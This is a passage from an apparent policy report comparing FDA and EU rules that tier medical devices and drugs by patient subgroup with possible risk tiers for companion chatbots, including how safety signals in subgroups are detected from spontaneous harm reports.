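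The FDA's final order of 26 December 2018 added catatonia to the proposed class II uses and lowered the minimum age from 18 to 13. An ECT machine is therefore class II when its manufacturer markets it for catatonia or a severe depressive episode in patients aged 13 and over who have not responded to other treatments or who need a rapid response. The same machine is class III for the other uses the order covers, including schizophrenia and mania, and for depression or catatonia in patients under 13.

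The age limit changed because the comments included 29 articles on ECT in children and adolescents, half of them published after the 2011 meeting. Most of the studies were small and looked back at past patients. In one, about 80% of the 22 young people treated at a hospital over ten years were much or very much improved when they left. Another compared 16 patients with bipolar disorder who had ECT with 16 who refused it. Those who had ECT spent an average of 74 days in hospital, compared with 176 for the others, although people who refuse a treatment may differ from those who accept it. The largest review, from 1997, covered nearly 400 patients, mostly aged 13 to 18. It found improvement in 63% of those with depression and 80% of those with catatonia, but it cautioned that there were no controlled trials.

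Large trials would have been hard to run because patients aged 13 to 17 make up only about 1.5% of those who receive ECT. For children under 13, the FDA found only a few isolated reports and did not re-evaluate the age group. The line falls at 13 because the studies stop at about that age, not because the FDA found ECT more dangerous at 12 than at 13.

The FDA considered more than the type of study when it judged the evidence for ECT. No randomised trial had tested ECT for catatonia, but eight observational studies with 346 patients reported response rates of 80% to 100%. The FDA accepted this evidence partly because someone who cannot speak or move is unlikely to recover through a placebo effect. For schizophrenia, it had a controlled study of patients whom the drug clozapine had not helped. Half of the 20 who had ECT as well as clozapine responded, compared with none of the 19 who had only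 clozapine. The FDA called such results promising but would not extend them to people with schizophrenia in general.

The evidence for mania was similarly limited. At one American hospital, most patients with depression or mania improved markedly after ECT, but only 37 had been treated for mania, compared with 422 for depression. Patients with mania also had other treatments available. The FDA kept both uses in class III because it knew too little about each group of patients, even though the results for those studied were encouraging.

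The order restricts manufacturers more than doctors. The American Psychiatric Association's *Resource Document on the FDA Final Order to Reclassify ECT Devices* (2019) explains that the class determines which uses a manufacturer may market the device for. A psychiatrist may still give ECT to an 11-year-old with catatonia or an adult with schizophrenia, and the association thinks expert consensus supports doing so in suitable cases.

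### Why the FDA did not count personal testimony

Many of the comments on ECT came from patients, their families and doctors. Some described successful treatment, and others reported lasting damage to memory. The FDA read these accounts but did not treat them as valid scientific evidence, which its regulations require for judging whether a device is safe and effective. It relied instead on clinical trials, observational studies, case series, systematic reviews and practice guidelines, and it excluded reports on single patients.

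The FDA excluded personal accounts because they lacked enough detail about how doctors had used the device, how much treatment patients had received and what happened across the relevant population. Suppose a woman writes that she has lost her memories of her daughter's childhood since having ECT. The FDA cannot tell from her letter how many sessions she had or at what settings, whether her depression or medication affected her memory, or how many similar patients lost no memories. A psychiatrist's letter about 30 years of good results has the same defect, and the FDA excluded such letters too.

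The FDA's rules make an exception for early warnings. The agency can consider scattered reports that lack scientific detail when identifying devices that may be dangerous or ineffective, but not when choosing a device's class. The woman's letter could therefore help start an investigation but could not decide the outcome.

A patient might object that the studies were poorly suited to finding the harm she describes. Several of the safety studies followed people for six months or less. One followed ten adolescents for an average of three and a half years and found that they did no worse on memory tests than similar patients who had not had ECT, but one of the ten reported a lasting memory problem. The tests may have missed something, or that patient may have been mistaken about the cause, and a study of ten people is too small to show which. The FDA did require manufacturers to warn about memory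 problems and to state that nobody had demonstrated the treatment's long-term safety and effectiveness.

By this standard, a mother's account of her son's conversations with a chatbot would not count towards the chatbot's classification. The Danish review of psychiatric records looks more like a case series, which the FDA sometimes accepts. But case series were convincing for catatonia because patients clearly recovered after treatment, whereas delusions often get worse without chatbot use.

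### Younger patients and a higher class for everyone

The European Union took a different approach to artificial joints. At the request of France and the United Kingdom, *Commission Directive 2005/50/EC* (2005) moved hip, knee and shoulder replacements from class IIb to class III, the highest class in EU device law. One stated reason was that surgeons were increasingly operating on young people, whose implants would have to last longer.

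The Commission gave several other reasons for the change. Hip and knee replacements bear weight, and they were much more likely than other artificial joints to require a second operation. Shoulder replacements were a newer technique, and replacing one could cause serious medical problems. Manufacturers did not always have long-term data before they sold an implant. They also kept modifying their products, and changes that looked minor had made previously successful implants fail early. The Commission did not rank these reasons, so the directive doesn't show that the use of implants in younger patients would have been enough on its own to change the class.

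Still, the reason resembles the one in the hypothetical chatbot example, where average risk rose as more vulnerable people started using the chatbot. Suppose a hip replacement lasts 20 years. It will probably outlast an 80-year-old patient, but a 45-year-old may need another operation at 65. If surgeons start operating on more 45-year-olds, the same implant causes more harm.

The EU did not split the class by age, so the older patient's implant moved up too. This probably affected him little, apart from any increase in price. The main new requirement was for an outside body to examine the design, the clinical data and any later changes before the implant came into general use, and the hip he received would be the same. A higher tier for chatbots could bother the commuter more, since the required safeguards might change the product itself.

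The new rules applied from 1 September 2007. Manufacturers of joints already on the market had until September 2009 or September 2010 to comply, depending on how an outside body had originally assessed the joints.

### Devices that people use without a doctor

Hearing aids show how a regulator can relax the rules for some users and keep them for others. In August 2017, Congress told the FDA to create a category of over-the-counter hearing aids. Advisory Board (2022) reports that the FDA missed its first deadline because of the pandemic, proposed a rule in October 2021 after an executive order from President Biden, and finished it in August 2022 after considering nearly 1,100 comments.

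According to the FDA (2022), over-the-counter hearing aids under the rule are for people aged 18 or older with "perceived" mild to moderate hearing loss. Hearing aids for children and people with more severe loss require a prescription, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The FDA therefore divided users by age and by the severity of their condition, much as it had for ECT.

The word "perceived" means that no professional has to test the buyer's hearing. A man with severe hearing loss may think it is moderate and buy the wrong device. The FDA also limited the devices' output to 111 decibels, or 117 for devices with a feature that compresses loud sounds, according to the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's *FDA Releases Final Rule for OTC Hearing Aids* (2022). The limit reduces the risk of hearing damage for anyone who wears the device, including a teenager who borrows it.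 But the man with severe loss may find the device too quiet and wait longer before seeing a doctor.

The FDA made its rules for tanning lamps stricter. In March 2010 an advisory panel recommended moving the lamps out of class I, and some members wanted to ban their use by anyone under 18. The FDA proposed the move in May 2013 and received more than 2,500 comments. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2014) put the lamps in class II from September 2014. The order also required a prominent warning against using them on people under 18 (Practical Dermatology, *FDA to Require Warnings on Sunlamp Products*, 2014).

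The FDA argued that people who knew the risks could use tanning lamps safely, but its own evidence gives some reason to doubt this. In one study, 58% of adolescents who used tanning lamps had been sunburned by them. In another, 66% of college-age women who used them reported reddened skin, despite protective measures at commercial tanning salons. Both studies came before the new warning, so they can't show that it failed, but a 16-year-old who wants a tan may read the warning and use the tanning bed anyway.

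The FDA could change the lamps' class by administrative order, but it needed a separate rulemaking to restrict who used them. In December 2015, it proposed a minimum age of 18. Adults would also have had to sign a statement acknowledging the risks, according to The Skin Cancer Foundation (2026). The FDA (2026) withdrew the proposal in March 2026. Us Weekly's *RFK Jr. Ends Proposed FDA Rule Banning Tanning Beds for Minors* (2026) quotes "support for personal choice and parental decision-making" as one of the agency's reasons.

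EWG, a campaign group that opposed the withdrawal of the federal limit, reports in *FDA abandons stricter tanning bed standards, leaving teens at risk* (2026) that dozens of states already restrict teenagers' access to tanning beds. So a teenager's protection depends on where she lives. Better evidence might not have prevented the withdrawal, because the disagreement was partly about whether parents or the government should decide.

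### A ban on one use of a legal device

The FDA has also tried to ban a device for one group of patients while keeping it legal for others. The device, which is class II, delivers electric shocks through the skin to discourage a behaviour. Some practitioners use it to help people stop smoking. One institution, the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, uses it on people with severe disabilities who injure themselves or attack others. About 50 people there had treatment plans that included the device or its potential use, according to a statement in the US Administration for Community Living's *FDA Proposes New Ban of Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024).

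Mezher (2016), in *FDA Seeks Ban on Electric Stimulation Devices Used in Aversive Therapy*, reports that an advisory panel recommended in 2014 that the FDA ban electric shock devices used to treat self-injury and aggression. The FDA proposed the ban in April 2016 and completed it in March 2020 with *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020). It had found risks that included burns, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and only weak evidence that the shocks had a lasting benefit. The ban left the devices legal for treating smoking. Li, Siddiqui and Gibbs (2022), in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, call this the FDA's first attempt to ban a device for a particular use. Gibbs had worked on the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center's legal brief against the ban.

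In July 2021, a federal appeals court voted 2-1 to overturn the FDA's ban on using the shock device for self-injury. In *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the FDA could ban a device completely. But it held that another section of the law barred the agency from interfering when a practitioner used a "legally marketed" device to treat any condition. The shock device was still legal for treating smoking, so it was legally marketed, and practitioners could choose to use it for self-injury.

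The FDA argued that it would be odd if it could ban a device outright but could not ban only its most dangerous use. The majority replied that a greater power does not always include a lesser one. The FDA also argued that each combination of an instrument and a use was a separate device. The majority rejected this, pointing out that contact lenses are one device even though they treat both nearsightedness and farsightedness. The ruling did not affect the ECT order, which sets different requirements for marketing different uses but doesn't ban any of them.

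Congress then changed the law so that the FDA could ban a device for some of its intended uses. In March 2024, the FDA's *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* proposed the ban again. This time the agency's evidence included research, expert opinion, information from state agencies, and input from patients and the parents of people who had received shocks. It had excluded similar testimony when it chose the class for ECT. A wider range of evidence seems sensible here, since some of these patients have difficulty communicating, cannot make their own treatment decisions and are unlikely to write to a regulator.

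The FDA planned to issue a final rule in May 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026). May ended without a decision, as JBizNews reported in *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*. By early December 2026, the FDA still did not appear to have issued the rule.

### Which patients a rule can single out

| Device | Users the rule treats differently | Time taken |
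|---|---|---|
| ECT machines | Patients with certain diagnoses, aged 13 and over, whose illness is resistant or urgent | Almost 8 years from the expert panel to the final order |
| Joint replacements | None | 5 years from the directive to the last transition date |
| Hearing aids | Adults with perceived mild to moderate hearing loss | 5 years from the law to the final rule |
| Tanning lamps: new class | None, apart from a warning about minors | 4 years from the expert panel to the final order |
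| Tanning lamps: age limit | People under 18 | Withdrawn 10 years after the proposal |
| Shock devices | People who injure themselves or attack others | About 12 years since the expert panel, with no ban in force |

The ECT order shows that one product can belong to different classes for different patients. The traits the FDA used in that order and for hearing aids all exist before the person uses the device. A regulator could write a similar rule for the 14-year-old boy, because his age is known or can be checked. It would be much harder to write one for the man who became dependent on his chatbot only after he signed up.

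Splitting a class also requires evidence about each part. In the ECT case, the FDA needed studies of adolescents with depression or catatonia, and studies of adults or of patients with other diagnoses could not fully replace them. Each additional split leaves fewer patients to study in each group. A regulator that wanted separate tiers for companion chatbots by age, diagnosis and recent bereavement might have good evidence for the largest groups and almost none for bereaved teenagers with depression.

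Much of the delay had little to do with research. Almost five years passed between the expert meeting on ECT and the FDA's proposal, and another three before the final order. For tanning lamps, the FDA took about three years to propose a change and one more to finalize it. The shock-device ban had to wait for a court case and a change in the law. Some of this delay is avoidable, and Congress tried to reduce it in 2012 by letting the FDA reclassify devices through orders instead of full rulemaking.

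But the slow steps, such as public consultation, can also improve the result. When the FDA proposed its ECT rule in 2015, it planned to keep the devices in class III for all patients under 18. It changed that plan after public commenters sent in studies of adolescents.

The FDA could cite a 1997 review in a 2018 order on ECT because the treatment was still similar enough for old evidence to be useful. Chatbots change much faster. If a regulator had started an eight-year process when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it would finish in late 2030, when hardly anyone would still use the systems in its early studies. Even a year-old study might be out of date, given how much a single update to GPT-5 improved its replies on OpenAI's mental health tests.

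### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

A device manufacturer has to state what its product treats. The FDA could put ECT for depression in one class and ECT for schizophrenia in another because manufacturers market the machine for particular conditions. A general-purpose assistant, such as the one the widow uses for help with letters and for companionship, has no list of intended uses. The court case over shock devices shows that restricting one use of a product can be legally difficult even when the product has only a few uses.

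ECT also involves a doctor who examines the patient. The FDA did not define "treatment-resistant" or say who needs a rapid response, leaving both judgements to the psychiatrist. It listed 14 health risks of ECT for depression and catatonia. For ten of them, including death, the only safeguard it listed was labelling. That may be reasonable when a trained person reads the label, checks the patient's heart and tests her memory during the course of treatment, but nobody does anything similar for a widow who opens an app.

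The doctor also matters when a device is used outside its approved purposes. A psychiatrist who gives ECT to an 11-year-old must weigh the risks and take responsibility for the decision. A 14-year-old who lies about his age to use a chatbot for adults is also using a product outside its intended purpose, but no professional has considered whether this is wise. Protecting professional judgement is therefore a poor reason for a law to leave such use of chatbots unrestricted.

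Hearing aids and tanning lamps are therefore closer comparisons than ECT. People can use them without seeing a doctor, and they may misjudge their own condition or ignore a warning. The limit on hearing-aid volume is the most attractive of the safeguards because it works even when the wrong person uses the device. Chatbots have no single equivalent of volume. A provider could limit daily use, but the trials of ChatGPT and Replika did not establish how many hours are harmful, or for whom. The content of the conversation may matter more than its length.

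A chatbot provider can study conversations and find signs of harm within days, while a company that makes tanning lamps may never learn who used them. This could speed up the collection of evidence, although the provider holds the data and has an interest in the result.

The two systems also treat missing evidence in opposite ways. Under US law, a new type of device is in class III unless the FDA reclassifies it or it is substantially equivalent to a device that does not need premarket approval. Under the AI Act, a new type of chatbot is outside the high-risk tier unless it matches a description in the law. ECT for children of 12 is in the strictest class because there is little evidence about it. Companion chatbots for boys of 14 carry only transparency duties, even though evidence about that use is also scarce.

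This difference affects who has a reason to produce evidence. A manufacturer that wants to market ECT for schizophrenia has to show that it is safe and effective. The provider of a companion chatbot gains nothing under the AI Act by studying its effect on teenagers, and a bad result could bring stricter rules. The EU could give providers a reason to do these studies by treating new kinds of chatbot as high-risk until they supply evidence, but then the commuter would have to wait for his chatbot until its effect on users like the boy had been studied.

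## How harm in a subgroup is detected

Trials of a new medicine are usually too small to reveal rare harms, so regulators keep collecting evidence after it goes on sale. Much of this evidence comes from spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or company describes a harm they suspect the medicine caused. With enough reports, researchers can also look for groups of patients at particular risk. *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection* (Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues, 2020) searched for such groups in 15.4 million reports from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database.

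A regulator could collect similar reports about chatbots. The parents of the 14-year-old boy might report that he hurt himself after months of nightly conversations with a chatbot. Like the letters about ECT, their report alone would prove little about the cause. But many such reports might form a safety signal, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation but not to prove the cause.

### Comparing one product's reports with the rest

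Analysts look for signals by comparing the reports on one product with the reports on all others. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which *Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis and vaccination* defines using four counts:

reporting odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d)

Here a is the number of reports on the product that mention the harm, and b is the number that don't. c and d are the corresponding counts for all other products. A ratio of 1 means the harm is as common among reports on this product as among reports on the others.

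A high ratio can occur by chance, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* uses a typical rule that a signal must have at least three reports of the harm and an interval whose lower end is at least 1.

Suppose a regulator has these reports on an invented companion chatbot and on other products:

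| Users | Chatbot: self-harm reports / all reports | Other products: self-harm reports / all reports | Reporting odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 6 / 40 | 60 / 2,000 | 5.7 | 2.3 to 14.1 |
| Adults | 20 / 4,000 | 1,000 / 200,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Everyone | 26 / 4,040 | 1,060 / 202,000 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.8 |

For minors, the ratio is (6/34) / (60/1,940), or about 5.7, which is a signal under the usual rule. For all ages combined, the ratio is 1.2 and the interval extends well below 1, so an analyst who didn't separate the age groups would find no signal.

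The signal disappears when reports from all ages are pooled because the chatbot has a hundred times as many reports on adults as on minors. If the chatbot resembled other products, about one of the 40 reports on minors would concern self-harm, so six is a striking number. Among all 4,040 reports, the analyst would expect about 21 to concern self-harm and finds 26, the same excess of five, which could easily be due to chance in the larger group.

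Chandler (2018), in *Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males*, describes a real signal of this kind. Amoxicillin-clavulanic acid is a common antibiotic, and aseptic meningitis is an inflammation around the brain without a bacterial infection. The combination did not stand out in VigiBase as a whole. But when Chandler separated the reports by sex, she found 18 in men, compared with an expected seven, and six in women, compared with an expected nine.

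She then looked for other explanations and found no sign in the reports that doctors were prescribing the drug differently to men and women. Plain amoxicillin showed a similar pattern, and research on the immune system suggested a plausible reason why men might be more susceptible. This additional evidence matters a good deal because the signal in men had only just passed her statistical test.

An analyst can also adjust for age or sex by stratification, which means calculating a result for each group and combining the results into one figure. This would not help here, because the combined ratio for the invented chatbot would still be about 1.2. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) reports that analysing the groups separately consistently worked better than stratification. In large international databases, separate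 analysis also found more real side effects, with fewer false alarms, than an analysis that ignored the groups. Small databases may not show the same benefit.

### Why the ratio is not a rate of harm

The figure of 5.7 does not mean that minors who use the chatbot are 5.7 times as likely to hurt themselves. To calculate a rate, the regulator would need to know how many minors use it. Six cases among 10,000 users would be about 1 in 1,700, while six among 10 million would be about 1 in 1.7 million. Even these rates would be correct only if every case were reported, which is unlikely. *Fifteen-year real-world pharmacovigilance of multiple sclerosis disease-modifying therapies* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about the FDA's database of drug reports, which has no reliable count of the people who took each drug.

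The ratio can also change even if the harm stays the same. Suppose 20 of the 40 reports on minors are complaints about a payment fault. If the provider had fixed the fault before anyone complained, six of the remaining 20 reports would concern self-harm and the ratio would be 13.9.

Reports on other products also affect the ratio. Suppose the regulator receives another 1,000 reports about minors who use a rival chatbot, and 300 of them concern self-harm. Self-harm now makes up 12% of the reports on other products instead of 3%, and the first chatbot's ratio falls from 5.7 to 1.3, an effect analysts call masking. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported harms. Masking could be a bigger problem in a new database of chatbot harms, where one or two popular products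 might account for most of the reports.

Publicity can increase the number of reports even if the number of harms stays the same. For example, after a newspaper covers a teenager's death, parents who would have kept quiet may report what happened to their own children.

Despite these problems, the European Medicines Agency cites research that found that reporting ratios correlated with the relative risks in later epidemiological studies. A high ratio is therefore a sensible reason to investigate further. However, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* criticises published studies that use such ratios to infer causes, calculate how often harms occur or rank products by risk.

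### Missing details, small numbers and chance

Analysts can't look for harm in a subgroup if the reports don't record who belongs to it. In *Adverse events associated with tirzepatide*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 47,294 reports to the FDA on tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. Only 1,266, fewer than 3%, gave the patient's weight. About two-thirds gave an age, and there were too few reports on people under 18 to analyse.

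VigiBase has no single field for whether a patient is pregnant, so Sandberg and colleagues had to infer it from other parts of the report, such as the medical history. Recent bereavement would be even harder to infer. A daughter who reports that her mother has stopped eating and talks to a chatbot all night may not think to mention that her father recently died.

When there are few reports, a few missing details can hide a signal. If four of the six self-harm reports on the invented chatbot left out the child's age, only two would remain in the group of minors, below the usual minimum of three. Even reports of serious harms can omit age. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Tumor lysis syndrome signal with the combination of encorafenib and binimetinib*, found 33 reports of a dangerous complication in people taking two cancer drugs together, but seven did not give an age.

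Duplicate reports can create a false signal. If a boy's mother, doctor and school each report the same injury, one case looks like three. The six reports on the invented chatbot include two duplicates of one boy's case and one duplicate of another's. Removing them would leave three reports and lower the ratio to 2.9, with an interval starting at 0.9, which would no longer count as a signal.

Searching many subgroups also produces signals by chance. An analyst who checks 20 harms in ten subgroups makes 200 comparisons. If the product causes none of these harms, each comparison has roughly a 2.5% chance of producing an interval entirely above 1, so the analyst can expect about five false signals. *Post-marketing safety surveillance of tetanus, diphtheria, and acellular pertussis (Tdap) vaccine*, a 2026 study, corrected for the number of comparisons within each subgroup, but this did not control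 the chance of a false signal across all the subgroups together.

Sandberg and colleagues used stricter intervals for signals in a single subgroup, generally 99.9% instead of 95%. They also required the result in the subgroup to be at least twice that in the rest of the database. They preliminarily assessed 354 of the resulting signals and studied 19 in depth. Seven seemed strong enough to announce, including hepatitis after the antibiotic ceftriaxone in people aged 75 and over. Most of the work therefore came after the statistical search, when people had to read the individual reports and look for other explanations.

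Stricter tests may take longer to detect real harms in small groups. The European Medicines Agency recommends requiring fewer reports for children than for adults, since children generally account for fewer reports. It also recommends keeping a short list of serious events that experts review regardless of the statistics. A chatbot regulator could put the suicide of a minor on such a list and read the conversations after the first death.

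### How many users it takes to rule out a harm

If no one reports harm, the product may be safe or people may be harmed without reporting it. Researchers can distinguish between the two by checking on every participant in a large enough study. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how many participants they need. If none of n participants comes to harm, they can rule out a risk greater than about 3/n with 95% confidence.

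The rule follows from the chance that no one is harmed, which is (1 − p)^n if each of n users has a risk of p. For 3,000 users and a risk of 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 5%. So if none of 3,000 users is harmed, the true risk is unlikely to exceed 1 in 1,000. If one user were harmed, it would take about 4,700 users to support the same conclusion.

All 3,000 users must belong to the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 2% of users and researchers recruit without regard to vulnerability, they need about 150,000 participants to include 3,000 from it. They could save much effort by recruiting bereaved people directly, but they can't do this for people whose vulnerability begins with use, such as the man who became dependent on a chatbot after moving to a strange city.

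The Replika trial had 31 people in its more vulnerable group. Finding no serious harm among them would have ruled out only a risk of serious harm above about 1 in 11 over the 21 days.

Larger studies can clear a product of suspicion. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts from the labels of three weight-loss drugs, after reviewing 91 placebo-controlled trials and a large study of insurance claims and finding no increase in risk (epocrates, *FDA requests removal of suicide warning from GLP-1 drug labels*, 2026). An overall result can still hide a higher risk in a subgroup unless researchers also analyze the groups separately.

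The rule of three works only for harms that would hardly ever occur without the product. Some teenagers hurt themselves whether or not they use a chatbot, so there would probably be some cases among 3,000 teenage users. For such harms, researchers need a comparison group and enough people in both groups to detect a difference.

### Antidepressants and age

In the early 2000s, the FDA was concerned that antidepressants might make some young people suicidal. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* explains that individual trials could not settle the question because they were too small and usually excluded people who were already acutely suicidal. The agency therefore combined 24 trials, which together included about 4,400 young patients. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* reports that about 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with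 2% of those taking a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide.

The trials averaged about 180 patients each. A single trial would need about 2,300 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 2%.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. MDedge gives the FDA's overall estimate as a relative risk of 1.95, or nearly double. A later analysis, described in *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides*, included more trials and found a smaller increase, equivalent to one additional young person with suicidal thoughts or attempts for every 143 treated. For every eight treated, one benefited who would not have otherwise.

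In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, the strongest kind it can put on a drug label, about the risk to people under 18. It did not forbid doctors to prescribe the drugs to them. The agency then examined trials in adults and found that the effect depended on age. US labels give these differences between people taking antidepressants and people taking a placebo:

| Age | Change in the number of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, per 1,000 treated |
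|---|---|
| Under 18 | 14 more |
| 18 to 24 | 5 more |
| 25 to 64 | 1 fewer |
| 65 and over | 6 fewer |

An average across all ages could make the drugs look slightly protective. Suppose 5% of patients are under 18, 10% are 18 to 24, 65% are 25 to 64, and 20% are 65 or older. Overall, there would be about 0.65 fewer cases per 1,000 patients, even though the drugs increased the risk for the youngest.

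An advisory committee recommended stating on antidepressant labels that the suicidality risk did not appear to extend beyond young adults and that older people might benefit, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Should Add Age Modification To Antidepressant Suicidality Warning, Committee Says*. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to people under 25. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* notes that the agency also took the unusual step of stating that depression itself increases the risk of suicide.

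Spontaneous reports show a similar pattern. *Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium* analysed reports to the FDA from 2017 to 2023. Compared with patients aged 25 to 64, the adjusted reporting odds ratio for suicidality was 7.38 for children and 3.49 for young adults. These reports only weakly confirm the trials, because people filed them long after doctors and parents had learned from the warning what to look for. The analysis also compares children with adults, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with the drugs.

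Researchers still disagree about the effects of the warnings. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, found 34 studies of these effects and judged 11 designed well enough to rely on. Several of these found that, after the warnings, doctors diagnosed and treated depression in young people less often, while drug poisonings and suicide deaths increased. The FDA had wanted doctors to monitor patients more closely, but only one study examined whether they did, and it found no evidence that monitoring increased. Soumerai concluded that the warnings may now do more harm than good, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

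Studies of this kind compare trends before and after a warning without randomly assigning which countries or patients receive it, so something else that changed at about the same time could explain part of the result. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses a weaker comparison, noting that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 14 has tripled since 2001–2005. Too much else in children's lives has changed over two decades to attribute that increase to a drug label.

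*Duty to Warn* argues that the trial evidence justifies the warning. The trials also showed more agitation and hostility among young people taking antidepressants. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Pies and Dawson (2026) find no increase in completed suicide among younger patients and an overall protective effect in adults. Both could be right, because a drug could cause suicidal thoughts in a few young people soon after they start it and still prevent suicides by treating depression. The warning could therefore be accurate and still lead to deaths if it frightened families away from a treatment that would have helped.

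MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026), a notice from the UK medicines regulator, describes a new boxed warning in antidepressant leaflets and a new card, both for patients of all ages. Patients and families had questioned whether the existing leaflets were clear enough. The regulator describes the risks as already known, so the wider warning is not evidence that the risk is the same at every age.

### Pulse oximeters and harms that nobody reports

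A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time. Many doctors would find an oximeter reading of 92% to 96% reassuring. When the reading was in that range, the blood sample showed less than 88%, a dangerously low level, in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second set of patients from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

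Smaller studies had found similar errors since 1990, but hospitals kept using the devices much as before. Spontaneous reports were unlikely to reveal the problem, because a nurse who sees a reading of 94% has no reason to suspect it, and if the patient gets worse, the illness is the obvious explanation. The researchers found the difference because they had a second, more accurate measurement and a record of each patient's race.

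The FDA's 2013 guidance suggested testing pulse oximeters on as few as ten people, including at least two with dark skin. Testing so few people could show that a device worked on some people with dark skin, but not how often it failed. The FDA warned about the devices' limits in February 2021, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers test them on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones.

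User-dependent harm from a chatbot may be as hard to notice as the oximeter's lower accuracy for one group. The widow is unlikely to report that she has gradually stopped seeing her friends, particularly if she enjoys the conversations that replaced them. The chatbot's provider can see how long she talks to it, but not that she has stopped visiting people. To find this harm, researchers would have to ask about her social life before she started using the chatbot and again some months later, and do the same for similar people who don't use one.

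### What AI incident records leave out

The European Commission used incident data in its May 2026 review of the AI Act's lists. Its main source was the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The monitor uses AI to collect incidents from public sources, mostly news coverage. The Commission examined all 3,791 incidents recorded worldwide between January 2024 and May 2025.

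Almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws that the Commission considered sufficient. The Commission selected about 30% for closer study. The incident summaries were often too brief to establish what had happened or how the Act would classify it, so the Commission used phrases such as "substantial part" instead of exact proportions. It could not classify some incidents.

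An analyst could not calculate a reliable reporting odds ratio for minors from summaries like these. News coverage also favours certain harms. Journalists are likely to cover a 14-year-old's death, especially if his parents sue, but will probably never hear about a man who has stopped answering his sister's calls. The database may therefore contain many of the worst cases but almost none of the more common harms that develop slowly.

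The Commission acknowledged that these databases are incomplete and not fully verified, but it still cited the absence of incidents as one reason for concluding that AI systems people use to teach themselves are generally less risky than those in Annex III. The conclusion may be right, but the absence of incidents adds little support, because a pupil learning incorrect chemistry from an AI tutor would not make the news.

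Official reports could fill some of these gaps. Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. It doesn't specify what a report must say about the injured person, and it doesn't apply to ordinary companion chatbots. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, their reports should include the victim or affected group, but the code doesn't specify age, health or circumstances.

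American rules on medical devices are more specific. A manufacturer that reports an injury to the FDA must give the patient's age or date of birth, sex, weight and relevant medical history, if it has or can reasonably obtain this information. The tirzepatide reports show that people may leave a weight field blank. But if a form has no field for a detail, analysts have to search for it in the written description, where the person reporting may not have thought to include it.

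### The minimum a chatbot report should contain

A useful report on a chatbot would need at least the following information:

| Information | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Product, model version and date | An update may have changed the risk |
| Type of harm, its severity and when it began | The harm may have started before the person used the chatbot |
| Age band | Minors may show a signal that disappears among adults |
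| Relevant illnesses and recent events, such as a bereavement | Age alone would miss the widow |
| What the person used the chatbot for, how much and for how long | Dependence may develop over months |
| Who is reporting, and a case number | Several people may report the same case |

The report form should let people answer "unknown" to the questions about health and circumstances. If the illness field is blank, an analyst can't tell whether the person was healthy or nobody asked. If the user or family agrees, the report should also include the relevant part of the conversation, because a one-line summary rarely shows what the chatbot contributed.

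To turn reports into rates, the regulator would also need the number of users in each age band, which the provider could supply every few months. Many providers know only the age that users declare, so a 14-year-old who gave a false date of birth would count as an adult user. If he were harmed, his parents would report an injury to a minor. The regulator would then divide the number of injuries to minors by too few users and overestimate the risk to minors, unless it corrected for false ages.

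Illness and bereavement are more difficult to measure. A provider should not have to ask every user for a diagnosis so that a regulator can calculate a rate. Researchers could instead survey a random sample of users, in confidence, and estimate how many are bereaved or have a history of psychosis. The survey would have to be large. If 2% of users had recently lost a partner, a sample of 5,000 would include only about 100, which is enough to estimate the size of the group but not to find a rare harm in it.

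## Changing a tier when the evidence changes

A regulator that finds a safety signal among chatbot reports still needs a legal way to act on it. Dynamic classification provides one by moving a use case to a different tier when evidence about its harms changes. The change applies to the whole use case, so if companion chatbots became high-risk, every provider of one would have the new duties, including a provider whose product had harmed nobody. A fixed scheme would also move a chatbot to a different tier if its provider started selling it as a recruitment tool, so that kind of change doesn't count as dynamic classification.

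### Three ways to move a tier

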